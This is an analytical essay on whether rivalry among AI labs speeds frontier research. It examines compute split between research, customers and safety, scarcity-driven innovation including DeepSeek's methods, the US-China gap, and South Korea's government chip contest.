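Anthropic's prospectus treats pacing frontier AI development as a task for the whole industry rather than one lab alone, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Yet the company also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A lab can evidently accept some delay while its rivals continue, although this one case does not show how much.

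### The pull of customers

Labs in Gan's racing model earn nothing from customers before the race ends, so they lose nothing by giving customers fewer chips. When four labs race, customers get no chips. They also get none when three labs race and each must put 25% of its compute into safety, because the labs respond by raising research from 50% to 75% of their compute.

A lab that stopped serving customers would lose much of the income that pays for its chips. Competition makes that loss worse, because customers who cannot get enough use of one lab's models can switch to another's. A lab with rivals therefore has a reason to keep more chips for customers than it would without them.

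Labs lose customers to rivals with better models. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi partly blames a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' in practical use. To keep its customers, a lab needs enough chips to serve them and enough research to improve its models.

Labs can speed up research more by taking chips from customers than from safety, because customers use many more of them. In Gan's scenario, 50% of compute goes to research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Racing labs would finish about two weeks sooner if they moved all their safety chips to research, and 3.4 months sooner if they moved all their customers' chips.

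A lab could also do more safety work without slowing research by taking the compute from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that raising the safety share from 5% to about 15% this way would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, with no delay. If the same ten percentage points came from research instead, the arrival-time formula gives a delay of about 1.3 months. Using more of the safety compute early, when it protects against more of the danger ahead, would lower the chance to about 51% without taking any more compute from customers. A single developer could more easily ask customers to wait, since they would have no competitor to switch to.

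Labs have disclosed little about how much compute they give to safety. Anthropic gave safety 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, or about 4% of its total compute, close to the 5% Gan assumes. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the promise covered only the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the full 20% would have been little more than 1% of its compute two years later.

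### How labs divide compute between research and service

Financial reports give a rough picture of how labs divide their spending on compute. The shares in this table count only research and service, except for Anthropic in 2026, where they are shares of all its compute:

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $4 billion | $1.8 billion | About 70% |
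| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI compiled OpenAI's 2024 figures from press reports. The $4 billion includes $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI spread over several years, so the true share was probably higher. Gan puts it at about three quarters. Epoch AI calls its 2025 figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

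The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell as the company devoted more compute to its users, which fits the idea that serving customers takes chips away from research. But its total compute more than quadrupled in 2025, so the amount available for research still roughly tripled. MiniMax and Z.ai, which had much less revenue, used most of their compute for research.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Its compute spending rose by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. About $4.7 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, and only $1.4 billion to serving paying customers, even though revenue rose 14-fold. If the elasticity of research speed to research compute is 0.5, a lab that raised the share of compute it uses for training, research and internal work from OpenAI's 50% to Anthropic's 66% would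 do research about 15% faster with the same chips. The gain would be somewhat smaller if part of the 66% went to routine internal work.

Anthropic could probably have sold more compute. It told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply, and each dollar it spent on serving them brought in nearly $7. Additional customers might have paid less, but the margin was wide enough to suggest that the company gave up revenue to keep compute for research and internal use.

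Rivalry may explain part of that choice. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. A developer without rivals might also put research first if it expected equally large profits from better models, but it would not fear that someone else would build them sooner.

### Usage limits and the Sora closure

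Two decisions in 2026 show how labs ration chips among their customers. Anthropic limited how much customers could use its models, which frustrated many of them, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app.

Usage limits stop customer demand from taking chips that a lab has set aside for other work, but they don't necessarily increase the share of chips used for research. If Anthropic kept 30% of its chips for customers before and after a limit, the limit would only divide the same chips among more people. The spending figures show research growing faster than service at Anthropic, but they cannot show how much the limits contributed.

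How much closing Sora sped up OpenAI's research depends on where its chips went. Suppose video generation had used 5% of the company's compute and research 50%. If all of Sora's chips had gone to research, the pace of research would have risen by about 5%. If they had gone to customers using OpenAI's coding tools, the pace would not have changed, though the company might have earned more from each chip. Even a developer with no rivals would have a reason to drop a product that earned little for the compute it used if it had too few chips. The closure is therefore better evidence that chips were scarce than that rivalry moved them into research.

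### Release dates and OpenAI's code red

In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other plans, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later in December, about a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI could not have developed a new model from scratch in the days between the announcement and the release, though the timing makes it look as if competition sped up AI. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months. She said the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week.

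A lab often has an unreleased model that is finished or nearly finished. If it releases that model in December instead of January because a competitor is succeeding, customers get it a month sooner, but the frontier, which includes unreleased models, does not advance. A developer without rivals would have less reason to hurry its releases, so comparing release dates with and without rivalry would exaggerate how much rivalry speeds up research.

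Moving staff and chips from advertising to ChatGPT does not necessarily speed up research, because much of the work that makes a chatbot faster or more reliable does not help develop the next generation of models. An early release can slow research for a while if the new model attracts users and the lab has to take chips from experiments to serve them. But it also lets competitors study the model sooner, which may help them catch up.

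Later releases can help show whether a rival made a lab hurry a single release or do research faster. Suppose a lab had planned to release models in months 6, 12 and 18. If the rival only makes it hurry the second model, that release moves to month 11 and the third stays in month 18. If the lab's research speeds up, the second might still come in month 11, but the third might come in month 16. OpenAI's releases after the code red are a poor test, because its AI agents took on much more research work in 2026 and could have shortened the intervals even without pressure from Google.

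## Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

A lab that cannot get more chips, or divert more from serving customers, can still speed up its research by finding methods that need less compute. Economists have long argued that shortages encourage this kind of invention. If they are right, three rivals with a third of the chips each might look harder for ways to save compute than a single developer with all of them.

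### Induced innovation

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on researchers. A method that cuts its compute use by 10% saves $400 million a year. If the price of compute doubles and the lab still needs as much, the same method saves $800 million, while a 10% saving in researchers' time is still worth $100 million.

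But the lab might respond to the higher price by buying half as many chips and hiring more researchers. It would still spend $4 billion on compute, and the method would still save $400 million. If the lab cut its purchases by more than half, the method would save less than it did before the price rose. A shortage therefore encourages compute-saving inventions most when labs have no good substitute for compute.

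Acemoglu (2010) argues in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that a shortage of workers encourages technologies that make an additional worker less valuable and discourages technologies that do the opposite. By the same reasoning, a shortage of chips would encourage labs to look for methods that work with few chips and discourage them from looking for methods that help only at large scale.

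### Energy prices and patents

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested Hicks's idea on American patents from 1970 to 1994, when energy prices rose sharply and then fell. He measured research in each energy technology by its share of all successful patent applications by Americans, so that general changes in patenting would not affect the result. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors.

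Inventors responded quickly to the first oil crisis. They applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, the year before it began, and 218 in 1975. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports that across 11 technologies, a 1% rise in energy prices eventually raised patenting by 0.354%. At that rate, a doubling of prices would raise patenting by about 28%, with more than half of the increase coming within five years.

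Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, because later patents were less useful to the inventors who followed. In a 1999 draft, Popp suggested that some of the early patents covered ideas inventors already had, which high prices had made worth selling. A chip shortage could likewise bring rapid efficiency gains from known ideas, followed by slower progress.

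Energy-saving research may also have replaced other research. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied home appliances such as air conditioners and gas water heaters. Over two decades, they linked a quarter to a half of the improvement in new models' energy efficiency to rising energy prices. Yet the overall rate of innovation in these products did not appear to depend on energy prices. If AI research works the same way, a lab short of chips will find more ways to save compute and fewer improvements of other kinds.

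### Cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The American Civil War began the next year, and the Union Navy blockaded the southern ports. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) uses the resulting cotton shortage to study invention, because the shortage took the industry by surprise and the British government hardly intervened. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had seeds that existing machines could not easily remove.

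Hanlon compared British patents for three kinds of machine that addressed these problems to patents in 19 other categories of cotton preparation and spinning. The three kinds made up about 4–6% of the patents before the war, more than 15% during it, and 6% again by 1867. In Hanlon's main estimate, the war roughly tripled patenting for the three kinds relative to the others.

The new machines seem to have reduced waste. Hanlon estimates from industry-wide data that mills wasted about 22% of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–1868. Inventors responded within a year or two, but their inventions made up for only part of the shortage, and British cotton output still fell by as much as half during the war.

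These inventors' machines also made a substitute, Indian cotton, easier to use, but did little to stretch the supply of American cotton. A lab that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips might similarly work on making other chips usable. Neither the cotton study nor the energy study compares industries with different numbers of competitors, so they are evidence about scarcity but not about rivalry.

### What a saving is worth to a large and a small lab

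Dividing the compute pool among labs makes each chip more valuable to its holder. With a research elasticity of 0.5, an additional chip speeds up research 1.73 times as much at a lab with a third of the pool as at a developer with all of it. If an engineer could free 10,000 chips at either one, research would speed up more at the smaller lab.

But a better method usually saves a percentage of a lab's compute, so it saves more for a larger lab. Suppose a method makes all research chips 10% more productive. A single developer with 6 million research chips gains the equivalent of 600,000 more, and a rival with 2 million gains the equivalent of 200,000. Each extra chip adds 1.73 times as much to the rival's research speed as to the single developer's, but the rival gains only a third as many, so its total increase in speed is 58% as large. Relative to its previous pace, each developer's research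 speeds up by 4.9%.

The larger developer can also apply the same research to more chips, just as it could justify research into cheaper inference that none of three rivals would fund. A chip is worth more to the rival, but that makes no difference here because the research uses chips too.

Scarcity can still give the smaller lab more reason to save compute if a project needs a minimum number of chips. If a training run needs 3 million chips and the smaller lab has only 2 million, a method that saves a third of the compute lets it train a model it could not otherwise build. The single developer could train the model anyway, so the method would only lower its costs.

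Epoch AI adds that labs with little compute may take more risks on untested methods. A failed training run wastes more chip time at a lab with larger runs, so the leading labs may prefer methods they know will work. However, a large lab can test a risky method in a small run, which uses a smaller share of its compute than the same test would at a small lab.

### How DeepSeek saved memory and compute

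DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that became efficient because it was short of chips. Three of its methods save computing resources in different ways.

The first, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory when a model answers users. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each earlier token it keeps lists of numbers that it uses to choose the next one. In a long conversation these lists can fill a chip's memory and limit how many users it can serve. MLA stores a compressed version of them instead. In its 2024 report on the V2 model, DeepSeek said that V2 needed 93.3% less memory for these lists than its previous large model and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. If memory had been the only limit, a chip could have handled about 15 times as many conversations. V2 also cost 42.5% less to train, but that saving came largely from a design that uses only part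 of the model for each token.

DeepSeek also trained its V3 model with less precise numbers. Labs commonly used 16 bits for each number in training, while DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the multiplications. This halves the memory those numbers take up, and Nvidia's chips can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast, though training as a whole speeds up by less because it also involves other work. Small rounding errors can accumulate over a long run, so DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In DeepSeek's tests, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

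Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning. In the standard method, a lab trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how good each answer will be, and rewards the first model for doing better than predicted. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the lab rewards those that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, those two receive a positive reward and the other six a negative one. The lab does not have to store or train a second model, but it does have to generate many answers to each question. DeepSeek did not report the overall percentage saved.

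A later method, sparse attention, saves compute on long texts. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so doubling a text's length quadruples the work. DeepSeek's version combines a compressed summary of the text with a closer look at the most important tokens. OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언* reports that this made training up to 9 times as fast and cut delays in answering by a factor of up to 11.6, with no loss of accuracy.

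### Export limits, rivals and earlier research

The clearest effect of export limits on DeepSeek was the software it wrote to move data between chips. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with American rules. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while they waited for data from each other, which would have been less necessary with ordinary H100s.

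MLA, 8-bit training and GRPO save resources on any chip, so a lab with plenty of chips could have wanted them too. All three built on published work from companies that had far more compute than DeepSeek. In 2019, Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed a simpler way to shrink the store of numbers that MLA shrinks. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 and published a number format for it with Arm and Intel in 2022. GRPO modifies a method that OpenAI published in 2017. The export limits may have made DeepSeek more eager to use these ideas, but they do not explain where the ideas came from.

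Competition for customers gave DeepSeek another reason to cut costs. It sold access to V2 so cheaply that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance lowered their own prices within weeks. But a monopolist would also benefit from lower costs, since it could leave its prices unchanged and take the whole saving as profit.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that export limits made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If compute-saving research responded to prices as patenting did in the energy study, that increase would raise it by about 18%. This rough illustration covers only the effect of higher prices and leaves out the chips that Chinese labs cannot buy at any price.

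DeepSeek's work with Huawei looks more like the cotton case. According to OhmyNews, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in remarks that leaked in July 2026 that it took four of Huawei's chips to replace one of Nvidia's, and that DeepSeek would close the gap with software. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips to DeepSeek, which cannot buy the compute it needs, and DeepSeek supplies the software and models that make those chips useful. In December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

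Huawei's chips had not replaced Nvidia's by then, at least for training. Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4, a model DeepSeek previewed in April (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). But two people in the chip industry said DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's chips to train the model (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*).

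Engineers who adapt software to Huawei's chips increase the compute that DeepSeek can use, but they could have spent that time building better models. Labs that aren't under export limits do this kind of work too. Anthropic, for example, spent years learning to use chips from four designers.

### Where the largest innovations came from

Epoch AI points out that the most important new methods came mostly from labs with a great deal of compute, which suggests that scarcity is not the main source of new methods. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models based on the Transformer, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with more compute, and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks a lab with little compute is more likely to be slower than the leaders at finding new methods than to be much faster.

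This record is hard to interpret because the leading labs also had more money and could hire more of the best researchers. The first Transformer needed only eight chips, so that discovery did not depend on Google's large supply. The record also covers total discoveries, not discoveries per chip. With a research elasticity of 0.5, a lab with ten times the compute would make only about three times as many discoveries. The leaders could therefore produce most of the important methods even if smaller labs made more discoveries per chip.

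A small lab's discovery can also advance the frontier if a larger lab adopts it. DeepSeek has published many of its efficiency methods, and Western researchers have adopted some of them, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. If DeepSeek found a method only because it was short of chips, and OpenAI then used it, scarcity at one lab would have sped up progress at the frontier.

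### Chinese and American labs in late 2026

American export limits have created something like an experiment, since Chinese labs work on the same problems with much less compute. Most estimates put the gap at five to ten times. The AI Futures Project assumes that the United States has five times as much compute. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In 2026, four American companies planned to invest $650 billion, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings. On average, each of the four planned to invest about nine times as much a year as Alibaba.

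The gap in capability is easier to measure, but its size depends on the test and the month. On its index of combined benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In spring 2026, Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). When both models score close to a test's maximum, a small difference in scores can correspond to a longer delay than it suggests.

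*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in July on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests between July and November, which accounts for some of the difference. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that China's lag could grow to nine months.

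A simple calculation shows how far behind the Chinese labs would be if they were no more efficient than the American ones. Suppose they use the same methods at the same time but have less compute. Suppose also that training compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods multiply its effect by two to six each year, the rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Effective compute then grows 10- to 30-fold a year, and the delay is the time it takes to grow by the size of the compute gap:

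| American advantage in compute | Delay if methods improve twofold a year | Delay if methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 8.4 months | 5.7 months |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 8.1 months |

A seven-month delay is therefore consistent with a fivefold gap in compute, even if Chinese labs are no more efficient than American ones. If the gap is tenfold, Chinese labs would have to use compute about 1.4 to 2.6 times as efficiently to be only seven months behind. Scarcity could have led them to become that efficient, but distillation from American models could also explain an advantage of that size.

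The calculation does little to explain how Chinese labs kept up with American methods, many of which are secret. It also applies the overall difference in compute to each country's best model, but a lab can put an unusually large share of its chips into one training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export limits affect a whole industry more than individual runs. One good model from DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that the limits failed or that scarcity helped.

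Attention goes to the labs that economised successfully. Mint reports that the export limits persuaded many Chinese companies not to try to build frontier models. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used most of his company's resources. He put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. Judging the effect of scarcity requires counting the research that these companies gave up as well as DeepSeek's savings.

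In 2026 the American government made it harder for Chinese labs to rent Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The company would have had less reason to wait if new efficiency methods could quickly make up for lost compute. But American labs strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the chip shortage contributed to any widening of the gap between American and Chinese labs.

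### Scarcity without rivals

Even a clear result from China would not show that competition makes labs more efficient. Both countries have several competing labs, and they differ most in their supply of chips. A developer with no competitors would also look for ways to save chips if it were short of them, and it probably would be, because researchers can nearly always think of more experiments than they can run. Google has one of the world's largest supplies of compute, but its researchers had to stop projects when a large training run needed their chips.

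A single developer could create scarcity on purpose by giving one team a tenth of the usual compute and asking it to match the company's best model. The developer could then apply whatever the team discovered to all of its chips. But the team might not try as hard as an independent lab if it expected to get more chips after failing.

Measuring how much dividing the pool adds to efficiency requires comparing a rival's savings with those of a single developer that held the whole pool. Suppose three rivals, each with a third of the pool, cut the compute they need for a given result by 30%, while the single developer, under less pressure to save compute, would have cut it by 20%. Each rival then gets 14% more from a chip than the single developer does. With a research elasticity of 0.5, this raises each rival's pace from 58% of the single developer's to 62%. To catch up through efficiency alone,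 each rival would have to get three times as much from a chip as the single developer does, using methods that the single developer had neither found nor copied.

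## South Korea's contest for government chips

In 2025 South Korea's government offered to lend chips to companies that would build large AI models. It divided the chips among competing developers and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months, so that the survivors would have more. By late 2026 it was preparing a second programme, which would give one lead developer over three times as many chips as all the remaining contestants had together.

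### Who received chips and who supplied them

The science ministry launched the contest in June 2025 to develop models that Korean organisations could train and run without relying on a foreign lab. According to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, the final target was at least 95% of the performance of leading models from the previous six months, so it rose as the frontier advanced.

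Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud (part of the country's largest internet company), the phone company SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI (a subsidiary of the games company NCSoft), and the startup Upstage. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the plan as a tournament that would go from five teams to four, three, and then two. The two winners would receive more resources throughout 2027.

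Two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, also supplied the contest's chips after winning a separate tender, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. The government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from them and lent these to Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were therefore renting chips to their competitors through the government, much as Google rents TPUs to Anthropic.

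If the three borrowers split these chips equally, each had about 1,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The government was planning a much larger stock of its own and expected to control 35,000 GPUs within two years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Government allocates 10.1 trillion won for AI in budget* (2025).

Kan and colleagues estimate that the state also spent about $45 million on data in the first round. Most of it went on books, news articles and broadcasts that all five teams could use, so they did not each have to buy them. Each team also received about $2 million to buy data of its choice.

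### A disqualification and a late entrant

NC AI came last in the first evaluation, in January 2026. Under the original plan the other four teams would have gone through, but the government also disqualified Naver Cloud. Naver's model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models to convert images and sound into a form a language model can process. The rule allowed teams to borrow a foreign design but required them to train every component themselves from scratch. The government made this clear only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver replied that it had developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but it was still disqualified.

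A developer interested only in capability would have no reason to retrain a component it could download for free. The rule makes sense for a country that wants independence from foreign suppliers, but it meant a team could lose its place for reasons unrelated to its model's quality.

To fill the vacant place, the ministry held an extra selection and chose Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees that has raised only $17 million. In the first half of 2026, Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each a little more than twice as fast as an H100. Kan and colleagues estimate that compute for its new model, Motif 3, cost about $15 million, including experiments. Motif could hardly have paid for that from its own funds, so the state's chips probably mattered more to it than they would have to LG or SK Telecom.

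### How the best-scoring model lost

In August 2026 the ministry judged the four remaining teams on benchmarks, experts' opinions and users' opinions. It later published the average and the highest score for each part, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, lists:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of the four | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
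| Korean state benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of the four contestants. The best Chinese model also scored 47 in November, but the two scores may not be comparable because the index's tests changed during the year. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists a version of Claude Opus as the leading model, with a score of 63. Motif reached 75% of that score, short of the contest's 95% target, which would have required about 60 points. The ministry eliminated Motif despite its lead over the other contestants and kept SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research.

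Under the contest's scoring, a large lead on the index earned few points. Motif's index score of 47 became 11.9 contest points, or about a quarter of a point for each index point. Kan and colleagues put Motif ten index points ahead of Upstage, a gap that they say has almost always meant a marked improvement in what a model can do. That lead earned Motif about 2.5 more points out of 100.

Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last in both the expert and user evaluations. The gap between first and last place was 2.4 points in the expert evaluation and 5 points in the user evaluation, compared with 4 points on the two benchmarks combined.

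The final result was close. SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points and Upstage with 69.9, according to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026), and LG came third. The published averages add up to 68.8, so LG and Motif must have averaged about 67.4, and Motif finished between three and six points behind SK Telecom. LG had the lowest benchmark score of the four, so if the ministry had counted only benchmarks, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif.

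Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had shown outstanding technology but had done less well on usability and practical application (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry praised Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and for working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, and SK Telecom partly for using its model in large commercial services. Such deployment is easier for a company with millions of customers than for a startup with 30 employees.

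Someone also complained that a model had been tuned to the benchmark. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. For the next round, the ministry raised its support to about 1,000 B200s per team. It valued six months' use at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

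### From several teams to one lead developer

The ministry had begun to doubt the contest before the August result. Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, and Korean officials concluded from the model's abilities that the gap was widening. In May and June they consulted about ten experts from large AI companies. By August they were considering whether to stop dividing GPUs among several companies and concentrate them on one.

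Ryu said in October that the government had asked the contestants whether it should keep giving companies more GPUs and letting them compete, or pool everything to close the gap with the frontier. They answered that competing at the frontier would take something like the second approach, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The government was proposing to spend much more money, and each contestant could hope to receive it, which weakens their answer as evidence.

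The new programme, as Ryu presented it, would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). About 3.9 trillion would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after the B200, and 800 billion would buy training data. The state would take shares in the project instead of giving a grant, and private investors would have to match its money. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but hoped to come close to the best open Chinese models.

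The ministry plans to choose a lead developer by competitive tender, possibly as early as February 2027, and to start work in March, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The older contest will continue alongside the tender and pick its two winners in February. Companies would compete for the new chips before the work starts, and the winner would lead the project, as in a contest between teams inside one company.

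The government first considered giving the new project to the contest's two winners. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that this might look like favouritism, because each company in the contest had received about 1,000 GPUs and the new project would provide more than 10,000. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reports that the ministry therefore opened the project to other applicants. The ministry had not decided whether to create a special company to run the project. In a November report, 이 nevertheless expects the two winners to receive the first offer to take part.

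Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) lists 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and training skilled workers, but gives no separate figure for the frontier programme. The vote allows the ministry to open applications, but it is not yet clear how much the winner will get.

### How much of the gain would come from pooling

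The new programme changes two things at once. It puts the chips in one project, and it buys more of them. The research equation can separate these effects. Suppose each of the three remaining teams has 1,000 chips, the research elasticity is 0.5 and the teams learn nothing from each other. Combining their 3,000 chips would make research 1.73 times as fast as at one team. Increasing the total from 3,000 to 10,000 would multiply the pace by another 1.83, leaving aside that the new chips are faster:

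| How the government uses its chips | Chips per project | Pace compared with one team today |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams, as now | 1,000 | 1 |
| One team with all the present chips | 3,000 | 1.73 |
| Three separate teams with the larger supply | 3,333 | 1.83 |
| One team with the larger supply | 10,000 | 3.16 |

Ryu compared the first row with the last. But three teams sharing the larger supply would each work slightly faster than one team with all the current chips. If the new project does better than the contest, much of the improvement could be due to the extra money.

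The pool would still be small by frontier standards. Even if each Vera Rubin counted as 20 H100s, 10,000 of them would provide 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The project may never come close to the leading American models, whether one team or several use the chips.

Like an AI lab, the state also divides its chips between building models and serving users. In November 2026, it was lending the equivalent of 512 B200s to three groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, which were preparing free AI assistants for the whole population, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). The contest's three teams had about six times as many chips in total.

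For 2027 the ministry proposed 250 billion won for these assistants, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and serve ten million people a day, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. SK Telecom takes part in both programmes, so it can get government chips both for research and for serving its users. The three groups compete to offer similar services and will need more chips as they attract more people. Unlike a company, the government gets no revenue from free assistants to spend on further research.

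### Did the contest raise Korea's standing?

Officials say it did. Ryu told reporters that a year earlier Korea was severely short of GPUs and few of its companies were trying to build their own models. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he credited the contest with helping a Korean model reach third place globally on the Artificial Analysis rankings. That seems to be a ranking of countries by their best model, in which Korea came third behind the United States and China. Motif 3 itself was tenth in the ministry's worldwide ranking.

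Between the two evaluations, the gap between the best Korean model and the world's best fell from 19 index points to 16, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. The whole improvement came from Motif, which had not taken part in the first round. The next-best Korean model, from Upstage, was ten points behind Motif's, so for the teams that had been in the contest from the start, the gap had widened to about 26 points.

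This still supports having several teams, though not the way the ministry chose them. If the ministry had picked a single national champion in August 2025, it would almost certainly have passed over Motif, a new company that had built only a small model. Motif got its chance because the ministry needed to replace Naver. A research director who controlled every chip might also have passed over Motif, and would have had no open place to fill later that could correct the mistake.

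LG's response to its poor benchmark score shows how a contest can change what a team works on. In November LG opened its K-EXAONE 2.5 model to outside developers for free. The company said eight weeks of further training had raised the model's combined score on 24 measures by more than 70%, and its score on one office automation test from 16.9 to 74.6. These are LG's own measurements. Fear of elimination may have made LG work harder, but the new model supports only two languages, down from ten, and some of the gain may have come from concentrating on what the next round was likely to reward.

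### Thin resources, duplicated spending and disputed tests

Critics said the contest spread resources across several companies in its early stages and took too long to choose a winner, so Korea could not keep up with frontier developers. This objection is strongest when the pool of chips is small, because a team with 1,000 H100-equivalents may need all of them for one large experiment.

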